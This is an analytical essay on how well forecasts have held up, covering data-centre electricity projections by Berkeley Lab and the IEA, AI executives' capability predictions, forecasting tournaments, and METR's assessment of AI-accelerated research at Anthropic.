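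Even an accurate electricity forecast can mislead someone planning a grid. To convert yearly electricity use E into the grid connections that data centres need, the laboratory divides by the 8,760 hours in a year and by the share of the connection they use on average:

capacity = E / (8,760 × share used)

If operators use an average of 50% of their connection capacity, the laboratory's rough estimate, 649 TWh a year corresponds to 148 gigawatts of connections. If they learned to use 70%, the same electricity would require only 106 gigawatts. Developers also request more capacity than they will use, and some request it before choosing a power supplier. The laboratory based its estimates on equipment data partly to avoid counting such projects.

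### The IEA's forecasts for the world

In April 2025 the IEA published *Energy and AI*, its first report on the subject, which projected that the world's data centres would more than double their electricity use by 2030. They used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and their use had been growing by 12% a year, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

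The agency reported a year later that consumption had grown by 17% in 2025, "in line with IEA projections" (IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). The forecast was accurate, but it was an easy one to make because 2025 had already begun when it was published. Claiming this success also slightly weakens the agency's usual defence that its scenarios are not forecasts, since an agency that takes credit for accurate projections should also accept criticism for inaccurate ones.

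The 2026 update projected that consumption would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, close to the path in the original report. In November the agency's figure for 2030 was roughly 1,000 TWh in its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about 5% higher than in the update, though rounding could account for much of the difference. Two revisions are too few for Nordhaus's test, and both are far smaller than the 76% rise in the IEA's renewables forecast between 2020 and 2022.

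The IEA expects growth to slow, as it also expected for solar power. Reaching 950 TWh requires growth of about 14% a year, down from 17%. The expected slowdown is much sharper for data centres that specialise in AI. Their consumption rose by 50% in 2025, but the agency expects it only to triple over the following five years, or about 25% a year.

This assumption is far milder than the one behind the flat solar projections. If total consumption kept growing by 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, and the forecast of 950 TWh would be only 11% too low. At 25% a year, it would reach about 1,480 TWh, and the forecast would be too low by more than a third.

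The IEA also attributes the slowdown to specific shortages. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists several that can delay a new data centre, including shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips. The agency expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. These constraints are real, but similar obstacles are part of the reason its older scenarios underestimated how fast new energy technologies would spread. Companies can also spend heavily to remove a bottleneck. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% in 2026. The agency allows for this after 2030, when it thinks demand could exceed its main projection. Its 2025 report put the upper end of the range for data centre demand in 2035 at around 4.4% of the world's electricity, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre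 demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*.

The efficiency gains that made the EPA's forecast too high are now much faster. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. It calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use.

Demand has grown faster than efficiency. If each task needs a tenth of the energy but AI data centres use 50% more in total, they must be doing about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the same kind. The main AI providers reported three times as many users, which leaves about five times as much work per user. The calculation is rough because these data centres also train new models, but it fits the IEA's observation that people are turning to video generation, extended reasoning and AI agents, which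 can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. A forecaster has to estimate both the gain in efficiency and the growth in demand. Both are large and they have opposite effects on energy use, so a modest error in either could make the forecast badly wrong.

### Where the two institutions disagree

The IEA's 2025 report projected that American data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab's main figure is 649 TWh, about 50% higher, although the two institutions use broadly similar methods. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips. Berkeley Lab's estimate is also about a year newer and does not model changes in the availability of grid power, which the IEA treats as a major constraint.

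The laboratory's forecast is hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast for the world. If American data centres used about 234 TWh in 2025, as the laboratory projects, those in all other countries used about 251 TWh. Subtracting the laboratory's 649 TWh for America in 2030 from the IEA's 950 TWh for the world leaves 301 TWh for other countries, growth of less than 4% a year. With the November figure of 1,000 TWh, the growth is about 7% a year. Either rate seems low, since the IEA expects significant growth in Europe and Japan. Unless the two institutions are counting different things, the laboratory's forecast is probably too high, the IEA's is too low, or both.

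| Published | Institution | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | EPA | US, 2011 | about 107 TWh | 58–68 TWh | +0.45 to +0.61 |
| 2016 | Berkeley Lab | US, 2020 | 73 TWh | up to 106 TWh | as low as −0.37 |
| 2024 | Berkeley Lab | US, 2028 | 325–580 TWh | Too early | |
| 2025 | IEA | US, 2030 | about 430 TWh | Too early | |
| 2026 | Berkeley Lab | US, 2028 | 464 TWh | Too early | |
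| 2026 | Berkeley Lab | US, 2030 | 649 TWh | Too early | |
| 2026 (update) | IEA | World, 2030 | 950 TWh | Too early | |
| 2026 (November) | IEA | World, 2030 | roughly 1,000 TWh | Too early | |

### Economic effects and legal thresholds

Some official projections about AI will be difficult to score even when their date arrives. The IEA, working with the OECD, estimated that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. It also estimated that known uses of AI could save about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use, if companies overcome barriers such as a lack of digital skills. Nobody will be able to observe a 2035 without AI, so an auditor could check assumptions such as how many companies adopted it, but not AI's effect on energy use.

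Laws can also contain implicit forecasts. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither text includes a prediction of how many models will cross its threshold, so there is no number to check against the outcome. But a fixed threshold singles out the most powerful models only while few developers can afford that much computing. If the computing used to train a typical leading model grew fourfold a year, for example, it would rise from the European threshold to the American one in about 20 months. More efficient training could cause the opposite problem by letting developers build equally capable models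 below the threshold. The drafters evidently expected the thresholds to become outdated, because both texts gave officials the power to change them.

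## AI companies' own forecasts, set against independent forecasters

AI companies make bolder forecasts than governments do and often give dates, so the deadlines for some of their predictions have already passed. The table below covers public predictions made since January 2025 by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which all develop leading AI models, or by the men who run them (Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk). Each prediction names something AI would be able to do and gives a deadline. Predictions were included regardless of whether they came true or their deadlines have passed. The list is incomplete because executives make predictions constantly and journalists mostly repeat the striking ones, so its success rate is weak evidence of how often these companies are right.

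| Made | By | Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the US government | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | End of 2027 | Open |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, on its website | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Too high |
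| March 2025 | Amodei | AI might write essentially all code in 12 months | March 2026 | Nearly true at Anthropic, probably far from true in most businesses |
| October 2025 | Altman | "Plausible" that OpenAI will have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | OpenAI says it succeeded |
| October 2025 | Altman | "Plausible" that OpenAI will have "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |
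| January 2026 | Amodei | The industry may be six to twelve months from AI doing most software engineering | January 2027 | Open |
| November 2026 | Musk | Grok 5 will pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months | February 2027 | Open |

Amodei's forecast about code is the clearest miss. In January 2026, four months after the forecast's first deadline, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at about 20% to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic, so the forecast was still too high by a factor of at least 2.25.

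Amodei's forecast looks better if he meant only his own company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that the figure was not true even there seven months after he made the prediction. By late January, though, Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was more cautious in its risk report that August, saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Amodei's forecast was probably only a few months too early for Anthropic, but someone who had used it to plan for programmers' jobs across the economy would have been badly wrong.

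When Altman announced OpenAI's research intern goal, he added that "we may totally fail", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling it "plausible", which is weaker than a forecast. OpenAI judged its own success, declaring the goal met on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026). It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

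By mid-August, according to the company's data, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work in the research organisation. But a human had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with working "under human direction", but it doesn't show how well the system handles tasks lasting several days. Amodei's January prediction would require AI to do most software engineering unaided by early 2027. The same data suggest that it was not yet doing so in the first half of 2026.

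The prediction about powerful AI is hard to score because Anthropic never specified a test. Anthropic (2025) defined powerful AI as able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person working on a computer, work autonomously for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. AI has met part of this standard in mathematics. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician announced in November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, found while working with Claude. But mathematics is only one discipline, and proofs are unusually easy to check.

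International Business Times UK reported Musk's prediction in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). It should be easier to settle, since independent testers regularly compare the two companies' models.

### Forecasting tournaments before ChatGPT

Independent forecasters were mostly too cautious about AI in the early 2020s. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for paid forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual figure was 50.3%, about four times the forecast. The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

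The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other threats. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of its 172 questions. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to what happened in AI, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

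| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because progress in large language models drove all of them. A forecaster who misjudged that progress once would have missed every question, so these results are closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 1 in 500 for the specialists and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but those figures would show how likely each group thought the whole set only if the outcomes were independent.

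The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among the superforecasters and $3.50 among the specialists. The superforecasters' forecast of how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air was too high by a factor of 32, and the specialists' was too high by a factor of 60. General caution about new technology therefore cannot explain their errors on AI, just as it cannot explain the IEA's record.

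Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. As individuals, neither group beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Each group's median forecast was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules had an advantage, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore weaker evidence for using trend rules on AI, where the important quantities change fast.

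### Forecasts made since 2025

By 2025, forecasters had begun to expect rapid progress on benchmarks. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues introduced a very hard set of questions on which the best model scored 8%. They thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% with tools in November 2026. The expectation of fast progress was clearly right, but this score came eleven months after the deadline, so it doesn't show whether models exceeded 50% on time.

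More recently, forecasters have overestimated progress on some benchmarks. The best-known example is "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. "AI 2027" predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey on AI in 2025 predicted 88% by the end of that year, and the outcome was 81%.

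To combine very different predictions into one grade, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 0.65. At that pace, an event the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months (21 / 0.65) and happen in December 2027. By July 2026, new data had raised the estimate to about 0.75, which would bring the event forward to August 2027.

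This audit is unusually thorough, but the authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they weight them. Averaging within categories first gives between 0.58 and 0.66, while treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. One grade also depends on which forecast is used, because the curve the authors published contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was advancing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast they had intended.

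Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI progress, also had trouble forecasting the time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon for software tasks was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

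The next model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and appeared only two and a half months after the previous record-holder. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was already much too conservative. The evidence for this was thin, since the 95% range for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were too few long tasks to measure such models well, so by 2026 forecasts on this measure were becoming hard to score.

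### A company's estimate that was too low

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made the company's own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

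The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to reaching 2. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company passes a threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and the extra speed is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

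METR's own estimate came from an 11-week investigation that ended in late October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

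That ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR considered most of the alternatives about equally good fits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger. A single jump could explain the results for the public models alone, so the unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change.

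METR based its conclusion on more than benchmarks, but outsiders cannot check the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers go faster.

The public sentence in August and METR's finding in November may also refer to different quantities. By Benzinga's account, Anthropic was comparing its research with how fast it would go without AI. METR compared the total pace with the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a log scale, AI's contribution is

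2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

That is still below 2. On this reading, Anthropic's sentence was literally true and could have stayed true until October. It was flawed because readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the threshold, or that the private estimate was less certain.

Indirect measures would have given much higher numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated from similar figures that researchers must be more than twice as productive, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Research also involves deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish, so faster coding need not speed up model improvement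 by the same factor.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey was small and coarse. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

### Independent forecasters expected even less

Anthropic had expected more acceleration than most outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's finding therefore did not simply confirm its team's expectations.

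The AI Futures Project was surprised too. In August, the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4% even in its most aggressive member's model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's finding puts this speed-up five months ahead of "AI 2027". In February, the group had graded the same aspect of the scenario as behind schedule.

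The size of the August forecast's error depends on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's total pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising, AI's contribution would be 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, and the August model would need much less correction.

The group's forecast dates moved earlier through 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly. In the November update, after METR's report, every author expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the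 earliest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

Nordhaus's test checks whether revisions keep going in the same direction. Three revisions are too few to establish a bias, and each followed new evidence, but a reader in August could reasonably have guessed the direction of the next one. The November forecasts could also prove too early, because several extend the recent rate of progress or assume that it will keep accelerating, and METR's estimate of that rate is very uncertain.

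### Incentives to forecast high and low

A company that needs money gains from forecasts of rapid progress, because investors pay for future profits. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised over $93 billion, according to the AI Forecast Ledger. When the same company assesses risk, a high estimate can bring extra safety obligations, delays and scrutiny from regulators. Asymmetric loss would therefore lead a company to publish high forecasts for investors and low ones for regulators.

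Anthropic's wording fits this pattern in two places. The company was firmer about powerful AI on its website, where it wrote "we expect", than in its formal submission, where it wrote "could emerge as soon as". It also acknowledged in the private version of its risk report that the speed-up might exceed 2, but left this out of the public version. These two differences are weak evidence of motive, because careless editing could produce either.

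Other evidence suggests that Anthropic was not only trying to hide the acceleration. Brinsa notes that in September, before METR's report, Amodei publicly warned that AI was increasingly building its successors and called on the industry to slow down. In early November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. However, a company selling shares has mixed incentives, because rapid progress attracts investors and concealing a known risk invites lawsuits.

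If Anthropic had estimated low mainly to avoid obligations, outsiders without these incentives should have had higher expectations, but theirs were lower. Honest difficulty in noticing a change of pace can explain much of the August estimate, but not why the public version was more confident than the private one.

Independent forecasters also have commitments. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause in AI development, so an early forecast supports its case, but it has published evidence that events were moving more slowly than its scenario predicted. Anthropic, by contrast, decides which of its evidence outsiders may see. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a post reported by AP (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

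### Benchmarks and effects in the world

Accurate forecasts of what AI can do don't ensure accurate forecasts of how much people will use it. The table compares some of the forecasts above with revenue forecasts from the same period. The outcome for AI-written code dates from after the forecast's deadline, when the share was still rising, so the error shown for that forecast is a minimum.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
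|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | −1.38 |
| "AI 2027", 2025 | SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | +0.13 |
| AI 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | +0.08 |
| "AI 2027", 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | −0.11 |
| AI 2025 survey | Combined revenue of leading AI companies, 2025 | about half the outcome | | about −0.7 |
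| Amodei, 2025 | AI's share of code in most businesses | 90% | 20–40% | +0.81 to +1.50 |

Log errors make forecasts of high benchmark scores look better than they were, because no score can exceed 100%. "AI 2027" implied that 15% of SWE-bench problems would remain unsolved in mid-2025, but 25.5% did, 1.7 times as many.

Forecasts have been too low in some cases and too high in others, for both benchmarks and real-world effects. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022 and overestimated at least one in 2025. That year they also underestimated revenue, while Amodei greatly overestimated how quickly other businesses would let AI write their code.

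Revenue can rise without a matching rise in typical use because a few enthusiastic customers can spend a great deal. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding tool was earning over $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Yet in January 2026 most businesses still wrote most of their code by hand. "AI 2027" roughly anticipated this unevenness, predicting that assistants for errands such as ordering food would struggle to find users while specialised coding agents began to change programmers' work.

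A forecast therefore needs to specify whose use of AI it covers, as well as what AI can do. Even a forecast of one company's finances can be too low on one measure and too early on another. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was slightly above the scenario's figure, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

Newer projects should make such comparisons easier. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly every month. Because it questions the same people repeatedly, researchers will be able to apply Nordhaus's revision test. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave that a 9% chance, and the superforecasters 1%.
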